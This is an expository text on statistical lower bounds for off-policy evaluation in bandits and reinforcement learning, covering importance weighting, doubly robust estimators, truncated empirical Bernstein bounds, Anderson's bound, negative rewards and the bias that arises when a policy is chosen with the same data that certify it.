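Papers on reinforcement learning theory often call overlap "coverage". Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the largest ratio between the target policy's distribution and the data's as the most naive way to measure it. The largest ratio is close to the second moment in the running example, but it can be much larger. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, imagine a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. For a target policy that always gives the treatment, the weights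 of treated patients are 5 and 1,000. If one patient in a thousand belonged to the high-risk group, the second moment would be only about 6. With 1,000 patients, the variance term of the empirical Bernstein margin would be around 0.2 and the range term 8.6, even though the log would almost certainly contain no treated high-risk patient. Truncating the large weights is one way to reduce the range term.

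### Changing how often the log contains B

In the table, only the probability that the logging policy picks B changes. The target policy and the success probabilities are the same as in the running example. The last two columns are for 1,000 cases. The margin is the empirical Bernstein margin at 95% confidence, computed with the true variance.

| Logging probability of B | Second moment | Variance | Range | Effective sample size | Margin |
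|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 81.0 | 56.2 | 90 | 12 | 1.42 |
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 10.9 | 18 | 62 | 0.438 |
| 0.1 | 8.11 | 5.21 | 9 | 123 | 0.274 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 2.38 | 4.5 | 246 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 610 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.049 |

When B is rare, halving its probability doubles both the variance and the range. Doubling the number of cases would restore the old margin, so the margin depends roughly on how many times B appears, and adding entries on A changes it very little. A log of 2,000 cases with B at 5% has a margin of 0.278, almost the same as a log of 1,000 cases with B at 10%.

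### Episodes

Over an episode the weights multiply, and so do their second moments if the steps are independent. Suppose that an episode consists of $T$ independent repetitions of the running example. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=8.11^T,$$

which is 8.1 for one step, about 35,000 for five and 1.2 billion for ten. The largest weight grows as $9^T$ and is already 59,049 for five steps. A log of 500,000 five-step episodes has an effective sample size of 14.

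The target policy's most common sequence in a ten-step episode is to pick B every time, which it does in 35% of episodes. The logging policy does this in only one episode in ten billion, so a log of any feasible size is unlikely to contain even one example.

Episodes can be longer when the two policies differ only slightly, but their length is still limited. If the target policy picked B with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9, the second moment would be 1.11 for one step, 2.9 for ten and about 38,000 for a hundred. The largest weight would be 2 for one step and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so the range becomes unmanageable at much shorter episode lengths than the variance does.

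### Per-decision weighting

An action cannot affect a reward that came before it. Multiplying the first reward of an episode by the weights of all later actions therefore adds noise without correcting anything. Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the weights up to that step:

$$X=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{j=1}^{t}w_j\right)R_t.$$

Each term is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's expected reward at step $t$, because the omitted later weights have expectation 1 regardless of what happened earlier. The sum is therefore unbiased too.

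In the repeated example, let the return be the average of the $T$ rewards, so that the target policy's value stays at 0.68. Per-decision weighting then cuts the variance about fourteenfold at five steps and more than fiftyfold at ten. The largest possible value at ten steps falls from 3.5 billion to about 390 million. Both still grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the last reward is multiplied by the weights from every step. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as in a game that is won or lost, per-decision weighting gives the same estimate as weighting the whole return.

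Thomas applied per-decision weighting to the same 500,000 gridworld episodes whose largest ordinary weighted return was 68.261. The single-episode estimates lay between about 0.8 and 1.601, but they could have fallen anywhere from about −10⁵⁸ to 10⁵⁸, because some rewards were negative and a huge weight could multiply them. Thomas therefore judged the method "poorly suited" to lower bounds. To address this, he subtracted the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting and added the total subtracted back afterwards. This raised the lower end of the range to zero, but it also raised the largest observed value to 60.494 and left the upper end of the range at around 10⁵⁸.

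Rescaling the returns explains most of this reversal. Thomas mapped returns to the interval from 0 to 1, which changed the target policy's average return from −2.219 to 0.900, so nearly all of that 0.900 was a constant added by the rescaling. Per-decision weighting weighted only the rewards, not the constant. Subtracting the lowest reward first caused most of the constant to be weighted again.

### Subtracting a prediction

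Leaving a constant unweighted is an instance of a control variate, a quantity with a known expectation that an analyst subtracts from an estimate to cancel some of its noise. Here the weight itself will serve, since its expectation is 1. For any constant $c$ fixed in advance,

$$wR-c(w-1)=c+w(R-c)$$

has the same expectation as $wR$. Only the difference between the reward and $c$ now receives a weight.

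Even a guess for $c$ works well, and it requires no additional data. With $c=0.5$, the variance in the running example falls from 5.21 to 2.00. The possible values now run from −4 to 5 instead of from 0 to 9, so the range is still 9. The margin at 1,000 cases falls from 0.274 to 0.199, and the number of cases needed to beat 0.52 falls from about 2,400 to about 1,370.

A doubly robust estimate replaces the constant with a model $\hat r(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of each action in each context. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, use the form

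$$X=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)+w\big(R-\hat r(x,a_{\text{logged}})\big).$$

The first part is the model's prediction of the target policy's reward. The second part corrects this prediction with the residual (the logged reward minus the predicted reward), multiplied by the importance weight.

Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, both 0.1 too low. Its prediction for the target policy is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58. Each logged case then adds a correction.

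| Logged case | Share of log | Residual | Weighted residual | Doubly robust term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on B | 0.07 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.18 |
| Failure on B | 0.03 | −0.6 | −5.4 | −4.82 |
| Success on A | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.647 |
| Failure on A | 0.45 | −0.4 | −0.044 | 0.536 |

Multiplying the last column by the shares and adding gives 0.68, the true value, although the model's own answer was 0.58. The model's errors cancel for the same reason that plain weighting is unbiased. At every $x$,

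$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,\hat r(x,a)\mid x\big]= \sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,\hat r(x,a).$$

The amounts that the estimate adds and subtracts are equal on average. This holds for any model, however inaccurate, as long as the propensities are correct and the analyst fits the model on different cases from those it is applied to.

The name "doubly robust" refers to another property, which matters when the propensities are themselves estimates. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is then the average product of the relative error in the weights and the error in the reward model. If errors in the propensities made every weight 10% too high, or every weight 10% too low, and the model were off by 0.1 in the same direction everywhere, the bias would be 0.01 in size. Plain weighting would be off by 10% of the policy's value.

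### How much a reward model can help

The variance of a weighted return splits into two parts. Writing $\bar r(a)$ for the expected reward of an action, and leaving out contexts,

$$\mathrm{Var}_\mu(wR)=\mathrm{Var}_\mu\big(w\,\bar r(a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(R\mid a)\big].$$

The first part of the variance (3.51 in the running example) comes from which actions the logging policy took, and the second (1.70) from the randomness of the reward once the action is fixed. A perfect model removes only the first part. The model in the table, which is off by 0.1 throughout, gives a variance of 1.77, so refining it would lower the variance very little. With contexts, a perfect model also leaves a third part, because the expected reward under the target policy varies between contexts.

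The variance of the remaining noise is still multiplied by the squared weights. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) similarly states that the variance of doubly robust estimates depends largely on how similar the target policy's action probabilities are to those used to assign the logged actions.

A bad model can increase the variance. If B's true success probability were 0.1 and a model predicted 0.9 for B but was correct for A, the variance would rise from 0.80 to 5.40. The bound would remain valid, since the sample variance would reflect the increase, but it would be much lower than without a model.

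Even poor reward models have helped. Dudík and colleagues turned nine public classification datasets into bandit logs by choosing a label at random for each example and hiding the results for the other labels. A linear reward model fitted these data badly and gave strongly biased estimates when used alone. When the same model was used in the doubly robust estimate, it caused no bias, and the typical error was lower than with plain weighting.

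The range needs more care than the variance. In the table the terms run from −4.82 to 4.18, a width of 9, because the width for any one action is its weight times the width of the reward range. These intervals shift with the predictions from one context to another, so their union can be wider. Dudík and colleagues give a general limit of $1+M$ on the absolute value of any term when no weight exceeds $M$. Here that gives an interval from −10 to 10, a width of 20. Using this width would raise the margin at 1,000 cases from 0.192 to 0.287, which is wider than the 0.274 of plain weighting, even though the variance is only a third as large. The analyst should compute the interval from the actual model and weights wherever possible.

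Subtracting a prediction also creates rare low values, which plain weighted returns lack. A failure on B now contributes −4.82, and a log with too few such failures has an average that is too high. Waudby-Smith and colleagues limit each prediction to $k$ divided by the weight, so that no term can fall below $-k$. They do this for lower bounds whose tightness depends on the lowest possible value rather than the full range. In their simulations with predictable rewards, raising $k$ from 1 to 2 narrowed the intervals for long logs and widened them for short ones.

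Fitting a model also uses up data. If half of the 1,000 cases were used to fit the model in the table, the other half would give a margin of 0.317, worse than using all 1,000 with no model. If only 100 were used to fit it, the margin would be 0.207. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to save data. The first is to fit the reward model on the same cases used to find the target policy, since neither purpose requires fresh data. The second is to divide the log into parts, fit a model for each part on the others, and average all the results. That average is unbiased, but its terms depend on one another through the models, so the empirical Bernstein inequality does not apply to the pooled terms. Computing a separate bound for each part, with $\delta$ divided among them, avoids the problem but makes the range term larger.

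### Reward models for episodes

For episodes, the same paper applies the correction at every step, working backwards from the end. The model $\hat Q(s,a)$ now predicts the total of the current and all later rewards, and $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. Starting from $X_{T+1}=0$,

$$X_t=\hat V(s_t)+w_t\big(R_t+X_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Each step is a one-step problem in which the reward is the observed reward plus the estimate for the rest of the episode. Setting the model to zero gives back per-decision weighting. These are the variances for a single episode of the repeated example, with the average reward as the return:

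| Steps | Whole return weighted | Per-decision | Doubly robust, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.21 | 5.21 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 18,700 | 1,330 | 336 |
| 10 | 629 million | 11.7 million | 2.95 million |

The improvement from a perfect model is a factor of about four over per-decision weighting, which makes no practical difference at ten steps. The paper proves that this growth is partly unavoidable. When the analyst assumes nothing about how earlier events affect later ones, every unbiased estimator has a variance of at least

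$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}w_j\Big)^2\mathrm{Var}_t\big(V(s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance given everything up to the previous action, and the final state includes the outcome. The result covers discrete problems with a single reward at the end. A doubly robust estimate with a perfect model attains the limit, and the squared products of weights are still there.

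Stronger assumptions prevent this growth in variance. An analyst who knew that the ten choices in an episode had no effect on one another could treat each as a separate case, and the variance per episode would be 0.52 instead of millions. But if that assumption were false, the bound might not hold. The paper argues for accepting the higher variance because every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible.

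The paper's experiments include Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley, here over 100 steps. The doubly robust estimator usually beat plain weighting, even with a constant guess in place of the fitted model. The experiments also used approximate lower bounds to choose among candidate policies. The doubly robust version accepted policies further from the logging policy and so found better ones. When the candidates were deliberately bad, it was at least as safe as weighting alone with 5,000 episodes. These bounds used a multiple of the standard error and had no range term, so they did not guarantee their confidence level.

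### Choosing the logging policy

Whoever runs the logging can reduce the variance at its source. For a single target policy and no contexts, minimizing $\sum_a\pi(a)^2\,\mathbb{E}[R^2\mid a]/\mu(a)$ over all logging policies gives

$$\mu(a)\propto\pi(a)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[R^2\mid a]}.$$

In the example, this means picking B with probability 0.914, which gives a variance of 0.2161, compared with 0.2176 in a live trial. The gain is negligible and requires knowing the rewards in advance. Without that knowledge, the natural choice is the policy that minimizes the second moment of the weights, which is the target policy. Logging with the target policy means deploying it, so in practice the designer decides how often to risk picking B. Raising the probability of B from 10% to 20% halves the variance.

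A single log can be used to evaluate several target policies, while separate trials have to split the cases among them. In the running example, one policy picks B with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. With 1,000 cases, an analyst could run each policy on 500. If the analyst instead logs all 1,000 cases with A and B equally likely, the importance weights for each policy have a second moment of 1.64, which gives an effective sample size of 610. Eight more policies that pick B with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 would also have effective sample sizes of at least 610 from the same log, while separate trials would leave each of the ten policies with 100 cases.

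*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) develops this idea for rewards that are a linear function of $d$ known features of the context and action. Its example is a clinician with several pretrained models that recommend treatments. The models' recommendations for existing patients are easy to collect, but observing outcomes requires treating patients and waiting. The paper's algorithm, PRISMA, therefore starts by collecting the recommendations of all $K$ policies on shared contexts, without rewards, and uses them to choose a mixture of the policies for logging. It then gathers rewards under that mixture and fits one regression that is used for all the policies.

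The mixture minimizes the largest value, over the target policies, of

$$\phi_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi_k,$$

where $\phi_k$ is the average feature vector under policy $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of features under the mixture. If the features only record which action was taken, this expression is $\sum_a\pi_k(a)^2/\mu(a)$, the second moment of the weights. In general it is smaller, because the log needs to cover only the average features of a policy and not each of its actions. Amortila and colleagues report that its square root also governs the error of ordinary linear regression in this setting.

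Dragazis and colleagues prove that some mixture keeps the expression at or below $d$ for every target policy, however many there are. With two actions and no contexts, the limit is 2, consistent with the 1.64 above. Because of this limit, the number of reward observations that PRISMA needs grows only with the logarithm of $K$. In their bound for known features, moving from one policy to ten replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(20/\delta)$ and requires about 62% more cases at 95% confidence.

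The design controls only the variance term of that bound. Another term depends on the largest weight, and a mixture that is good on average may still give some rare action a very large weight. The guarantee also assumes that rewards are linear in the features, which ordinary importance weighting does not require. A log designed for low variance may also contain few of the cases that reveal rare serious harm, and collecting those cases requires a different design.

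## Truncating large weights

Multiplying weights over an episode can make the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound enormous, even if the largest weights never appear in the log. Thomas and colleagues logged 100,000 episodes of a simplified Mountain Car problem with 20 decisions each. Their target policy was the logging policy adjusted in a direction expected to improve it. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was more than a billion. They calculated this maximum by searching for the state and action with the highest ratio between the two policies' probabilities, just under 3, and allowing for that ratio at all 20 steps.

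At this sample size and 95% confidence, the range term is about 0.000086 times the range. The plain empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. Bringing the range term alone below 0.191 would require about 68 billion logged episodes.

Single decisions are easier because the largest weight is a single ratio. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) still uses the plain inequality for contextual bandit logs, with a known cap on the weights.

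### The truncated bound

Truncation replaces every weighted return above a threshold $c$ with $c$ itself. If returns are never negative, this can only lower the expected weighted return, so a lower bound on the truncated expectation is also a lower bound on the target policy's value. The truncated returns lie in $[0,c]$, so $c$ takes the place of $b$. With $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$, and $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ for the sample mean and variance of the $Y_i$, the bound is

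$$V(\pi)\ge \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The formula no longer includes the largest possible weighted return, so the analyst does not need to know it. However, the threshold must not depend on the data used in the formula.

The theorem truncates the product of the weight and the return, not just the weight. The two methods give the same result when rewards are 0 or 1. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024), which mainly studies a gradual alternative to a hard cut-off, proves that truncating the product is the best choice for one version of its bound.

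### Several logging policies

Theorem 1 of Thomas and colleagues allows a different threshold $c_i$ for each episode, which is useful when several policies produced the logged episodes. If each weight is computed with the propensities of the policy that produced the episode, every weighted return has expectation $V(\pi)$, but the ranges of these returns can differ greatly.

Thomas illustrates the problem with 100 variables, one of which can reach 100 while the others cannot exceed 0.1. The plain empirical Bernstein inequality has to use the widest range for all of them, which gives a range term of 8.7 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality adds up the squared ranges separately, and its margin is about 1.2. (Thomas prints 0.01, but his calculation divides by the number of variables once too often.)

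The theorem assumes independent weighted returns $X_i\ge 0$ with $\mathbb{E}[X_i]\le V(\pi)$, and thresholds fixed in advance. The proof begins by truncating each return at its own threshold and dividing by that threshold:

$$Z_i=\frac{\min(X_i,c_i)}{c_i}\in[0,1].$$

The $Z_i$ are independent and share the range $[0,1]$, so Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 11 applies to $1-Z_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

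$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Z]\ge \bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This has to become a statement about $V(\pi)$. Since truncation only lowers an expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Z]=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(X_i,c_i)]}{c_i}\le \frac{V(\pi)}{n}\sum_i\frac1{c_i}=\frac{V(\pi)}{\tilde c},$$

where $\tilde c=n/\sum_i(1/c_i)$ is the harmonic mean of the thresholds. Combining the two inequalities and multiplying by $\tilde c$ gives the theorem:

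$$V(\pi)\ge\tilde c\left(\bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\right).$$

When the thresholds are equal, this is the formula for a single $c$. In Thomas's example, setting each threshold to the variable's own range reduces the range term from 8.7 to 0.009, provided all 100 variables have the same mean.

The proof requires only that $\mathbb{E}[X_i] \le V(\pi)$, so the bound holds even when the logging policy never takes some action that the target policy takes. If the logging policy in the running example always picks A, the result is a lower bound on 0.05, which makes it a valid but loose lower bound on the target policy's value of 0.68.

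The theorem also gives a tighter bound in the earlier example, where the logging policy changed halfway through the log and the common range of 9 gave a margin of about 0.225. Setting the thresholds to 9 for the first half and 1.8 for the second changes no return, but it gives each case in the second half five times as much influence on the estimate as each case in the first. The margin falls to about 0.129. Almost all of the information comes from the second half, which has a margin of 0.131 on its own.

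### When truncation helps

In the running example, truncating the value 9 to 3 lowers the bound from 0.406 to about 0.17 with 1,000 cases. The margin shrinks to about a third, because nearly all of the variance and the whole range come from that value, but the contribution of successes on B also falls from 0.63 to 0.21.

Truncation helps when the largest weights belong to cases that contribute little to the value. In the earlier example from Waudby-Smith and colleagues, one patient in a thousand is at high risk and has a weight of 1,000 when treated, while the others have a weight of 5. With 1,000 patients, all of whom recover if treated, the margin is about 8.8. Truncating at 5 reduces it to about 0.21 and lowers the mean by only 0.001. The result is almost the same as assuming that the treatment fails for every high-risk patient, so it cannot be used to judge whether the treatment is safe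 for them.

Episodes usually fall between these two cases. The table below applies the bound to episodes made of five independent repetitions of the running example, with the average reward as the return. The target policy's value is 0.68. The figures use the true means and variances, and each threshold maximizes the bound.

| Episodes | Plain bound | Best threshold | Mean after truncation | Truncated bound |
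|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −5.58 | 583 | 0.265 | 0.125 |
| 1 million | −0.20 | 729 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
| 10 million | 0.51 | 59,049 (no truncation) | 0.680 | 0.51 |

About 61% of the target policy's value comes from episodes in which it picks B all five times. The logging policy does this on average once in 100,000 episodes, and these episodes have a weight of 59,049. With 100,000 or a million episodes, truncation improves the bound because narrowing the range helps more than losing most of that contribution hurts. The resulting bound is informative, but far below the logging policy's value of 0.52. With ten million episodes, the log contains around a hundred of these sequences, and truncation no longer improves the bound.

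### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too high leaves a large range term, while one that is too low removes too much of the mean. Thomas and colleagues choose it from a random twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the remaining nineteen-twentieths. For each candidate $c$, they truncate the returns in the small part, take their mean $\bar Y_{\text{pre}}$ and variance $\hat\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2$, and predict the bound that the large part would give. They then choose the $c$ that maximizes

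$$\bar Y_{\text{pre}}-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{post}}}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n_{\text{post}}-1)},$$

where $n_{\text{post}}$ is the number of episodes in the large part. They never set $c$ below 1, because the value being bounded is at most 1. If the log comes from several policies, they split each policy's episodes in the same proportion.

An unlucky choice of threshold lowers the bound but leaves it valid. The main risk is that the small part contains none of the important episodes. The chosen threshold is never above the largest return in the small part, because a higher one would increase the predicted range term without raising the predicted mean. In the five-step example with 100,000 episodes, a twentieth of the log is 5,000 episodes, and one in ten such samples contains no episode with four or more choices of B. The threshold is then at most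 9, and the bound is about 0.05 instead of 0.125. Thomas later used a fifth of the data for the threshold, arguing that this wastes at most 20% of the data. With a fifth, about one log in 10,000 would produce a sample with no such episode.

The two parts have to be separate because the proof treats the thresholds as constants. Thomas identifies two steps that fail if the thresholds depend on the same data as the bound. If $c_i$ depends on another episode's return, the $Z_i$ are no longer independent, so Maurer and Pontil's theorem does not apply. If $c_i$ depends on $X_i$, the expectation of $Y_i/c_i$ includes a covariance that the proof omits. An analyst who tries many thresholds on the same data and reports the highest bound also tends to pick a threshold whose bound is high partly by chance.

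Bottou and colleagues took the fifth-largest weight in the log as the threshold and set every larger weight to zero. Their guarantee is only approximate because they used this threshold as the range. In Thomas's experiments, their bounds were lower than his truncated bounds even when both used the same importance weighting. He suggests his choice of threshold explains the difference, though capping large returns at the threshold instead of discarding them may also have helped.

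Choosing the range from the data is still common advice. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) suggests estimating the range constant from the largest weight in the calibration sample, after limiting extreme values. The paper's goal is an upper limit on risk, which can be too low if the sample misses large values. In the earlier 20-case log with no success on B, the largest weighted return is 1/9. Using that as the range would give a "95%" upper limit of about 0.14 when the true value is 0.68.

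A valid way to use the whole log is to fix a short list of thresholds in advance, compute a bound for each using an equal share of $\delta$, and report the highest bound. With ten thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, this makes the variance term 27% larger and the range term 62% larger than with one fixed threshold. Setting aside a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold increases these terms by only about 3% and 5%.

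### Mountain Car and Anderson's bound

Thomas and colleagues compared four 95% lower bounds on the Mountain Car data, where the average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Plain empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was around 100, about a third of the largest observed return. At that threshold, the range term accounts for only about 0.009 of the gap between 0.154 and the average.

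The last two bounds do not match the range stated in the paper. Both imply a largest possible weighted return of about 1.5 billion, or $10^{9.2}$, but the paper gives $10^{9.4}$, about 2.5 billion. The larger range would have produced bounds of about −216,000 and −9.7 million. Both bounds are useless with either range, so the discrepancy does not affect the comparison.

Anderson's bound, from 1969, avoids the range by using the whole distribution of the observed returns. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of returns below any level can be from the true share. With the constant that Massart found in 1990, the error is at most

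$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at every level at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The lowest mean consistent with this comes from moving the largest fraction $\epsilon$ of the observations down to the lowest possible value. For non-negative returns, the bound is therefore the sample mean after replacing those observations with zero. If $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$ are the sorted returns and $z_0=0$, it equals

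$$z_n-\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\min\left(1,\frac in+\epsilon\right).$$

In the Mountain Car log, $\epsilon$ is 0.0043, so the bound discards the returns of about 430 of the 100,000 episodes. The mean drops from 0.191 to 0.055, so those 430 episodes supplied about 70% of it. Truncation at 100 would instead keep up to 100 from each of those episodes.

Anderson's bound requires all the returns to come from the same distribution, which rules out logs from several logging policies. It can also be loose when the returns have no long tail. In the running example with 1,000 cases, it discards 43 of the expected 70 successes on B and gives 0.294, compared with 0.406 for the plain empirical Bernstein bound. Only errors in one direction matter for a lower bound, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ can replace $\ln(2/\delta)$, as *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) does in its corresponding bound.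 This raises the result to 0.332, which matches Hoeffding's bound because every discarded return is at the top of the range.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) proves that the two-sided interval of this kind always lies inside Hoeffding's. It can be half as wide when all the observations are equal. Schnitzer and colleagues found, in tests on data collected by running the policy itself, that this approach often did best with few episodes per task, while empirical Bernstein tended to be tightest with many. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) improves on Anderson's bound directly, giving a bound that is never looser.

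Thomas's gridworld experiments gave a similar ranking with up to 10,000 episodes. Neither Hoeffding's bound nor the plain empirical Bernstein bound ever rose above zero. In almost every test, the truncated bound was the highest of those with a guarantee. Anderson's bound was sometimes higher with few episodes, when both were too low to be much use.

### The advertising simulator

Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound on a simulator of a Fortune 50 company's website, fitted to records of real visitors. At each of 20 steps, the policy received 31 features describing the visitor and chose between two groups of advertisements. A click earned a reward of 1. Visitors clicked at about 0.38% of steps, so most episodes had a return of zero.

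The logging policy's value was about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the target policy's about 0.086, each measured by running the policy for a million simulated episodes. From two million logged episodes, the truncated bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. According to the paper, a guaranteed gain this small might not justify the cost of deployment. Adding three million more episodes raised the bound to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with the additional data.

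The gap between the bound and the true value shrank from 0.009 to 0.0057, almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. This suggests that the range term and the mean lost to truncation were already small, and that most of the gap came from ordinary variation. The margin in the first result, between 0.077 and 0.0765, was narrow. When the experiment was repeated over ten simulated logs, the standard deviation of the bounds was as high as 0.002 at some sample sizes, four times that margin, so a single log of two million episodes could well fail to certify the policy.

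The paper reports a bound of 0.81 after a further million episodes under the target policy. This is probably a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 is more than nine times the policy's value.

The same formula can give the confidence that the target policy's value exceeds a required value. The right-hand side is quadratic in $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}$, so the analyst can set it equal to the required value and solve for $\delta$. In the running example with 1,000 cases and an average of 0.68, the plain bound gives only 58% confidence that the target policy's value exceeds 0.52. Thomas and colleagues plotted this confidence for every possible required value to help a company judge the risk of losses of different sizes. A company that uses such a plot to decide whether to deploy a policy should still fix the confidence it requires beforehand.

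Thomas repeated the test with data from a different company. Each episode had ten decisions, and he subtracted the lowest reward before applying per-decision weighting. With 100,000 episodes, his lower bound for the target policy was 0.00447 clicks per visit, above the logging policy's 0.00432. The target policy's true rate was about 0.00496. This certification used a twentieth as many episodes as the first, but the experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the reduction to any one change.

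### Negative rewards

Truncating large weights keeps the lower bound valid only because it lowers the estimate's mean, which requires non-negative returns. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) similarly notes that the lower tails of importance-weighted reward estimates are always light, so only the upper tails need control. With negative rewards, large weights produce large negative values, and truncating the weights understates the losses.

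Truncating the weights in the running example at 3 lowers the expected weighted return from 0.68 to 0.26 when rewards are 0 and 1. If the same outcomes are coded as −1 for failure and 0 for success, the target policy's value is −0.32, of which failures on B contribute −0.27. Truncation changes their contribution to −0.09, which raises the expected weighted return to −0.14. With 1,000 cases, the empirical Bernstein margin for the truncated returns is about 0.07, so the supposed lower bound is about −0.21 and would exceed the true value in practically every log.

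This mistake can lead to the wrong deployment decision. If B's success probability were 0.4, the target policy's value would be −0.59 and the logging policy's −0.51. The truncated calculation would give a "lower bound" of about −0.32, which is above the logging policy's value, so the worse policy would be certified. Truncating the weighted returns instead of the weights would not fix this, because it would leave a return of −9 unchanged, while the formula assumes that none is below zero.

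The remedy is to subtract the lowest possible reward from each reward before weighting, so that none is negative, and to add it back to the finished bound. Rawat gives the same instruction for returns with a known lower limit. In the example, adding 1 to each reward makes the rewards 0 and 1 again. Subtracting 1 from the truncated mean of 0.26 then gives −0.74, which is below −0.32.

In effect, shifting assigns the lowest possible reward to all the weight that truncation removes. The average truncated weight here is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 instead of 1, so 0.6 is missing. Giving that missing weight a reward of −1 lowers the truncated mean from −0.14 to −0.74, the same result as before. For rewards between 0 and $M$, Bottou and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) that this kind of cut-off lowers the mean by at most $M$ times the missing weight. They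 estimate the missing weight from the log and use an empirical Bernstein bound to allow for error. Adding the largest possible loss to the truncated mean also gives an upper limit on the value, which is 0.26 + 0.6 = 0.86 in the running example before any allowance for sampling error.

Thomas obtains upper bounds by reversing the returns before weighting them. With rewards between 0 and 1, this means replacing each return $R$ with $1-R$. Subtracting a lower bound on the expectation of $1-R$ under the target policy from 1 then gives an upper bound on the value. Reversing the returns after weighting them would work badly, because their long upper tail would become a long lower tail, which truncation cannot shorten.

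Shifting makes the bound less precise, because

$$w(R-r_{\min})+r_{\min}=wR-r_{\min}(w-1).$$

The right-hand side is the control variate from the discussion of variance, with the constant set to the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$. The constant reduces the variance when it is near the typical reward and increases the variance when it is far below. If a reward of −1 were possible in the running example but never occurred, shifting by −1 would raise the variance from 5.21 to 22.3. The margin at 1,000 cases would be 0.56, compared with 0.35 for the plain inequality applied to the unshifted returns with their full range of −9 to 9.

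A tighter lower limit on the returns helps, sometimes a great deal over an episode. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and without better knowledge they set the lower limit by assuming the worst reward at every step. An analyst who can prove a higher minimum reduces the constant that the weights multiply. But if a return can fall below the assumed minimum, the shifted returns can be negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

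Doubly robust estimates have negative terms even when every reward is positive. In the earlier example, a failure on B contributed −4.82. Subtracting the lowest possible term from every term makes them all nonnegative, so the theorem applies, but truncation then reduces only the upper part of the range. The distance from the lowest term to the mean remains, and over an episode it can be as large as the weights.

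## Choosing a policy with the data that certify it

Every bound so far applies to a target policy that the analyst fixed before looking at the log. Analysts often also use the log to find the policy, either by comparing a list of candidates or by training a new policy on the logged rewards. If they then compute an ordinary 95% lower bound for the resulting policy from the same log, the bound can exceed the policy's true value in far more than 5% of datasets.

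### Why the winner's bound is unreliable

Suppose a company tests $K$ candidates, each on its own dataset, and each bound is false with probability exactly $\delta$. The probability that at least one of them is false is

$$1-(1-\delta)^K.$$

At $\delta=0.05$, this probability is 9.8% for two candidates, 40% for ten and 99.4% for a hundred. If all ten candidates fall just short of the required value, the company has about a 40% chance of wrongly certifying at least one.

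Choosing the policy with the highest estimate favours policies whose errors happen to be large and positive. Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0.52, and we estimate each from its own 1,000 cases with a standard error of 0.072, as in the running example. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 0.70, which is above the target policy's true value of 0.68.

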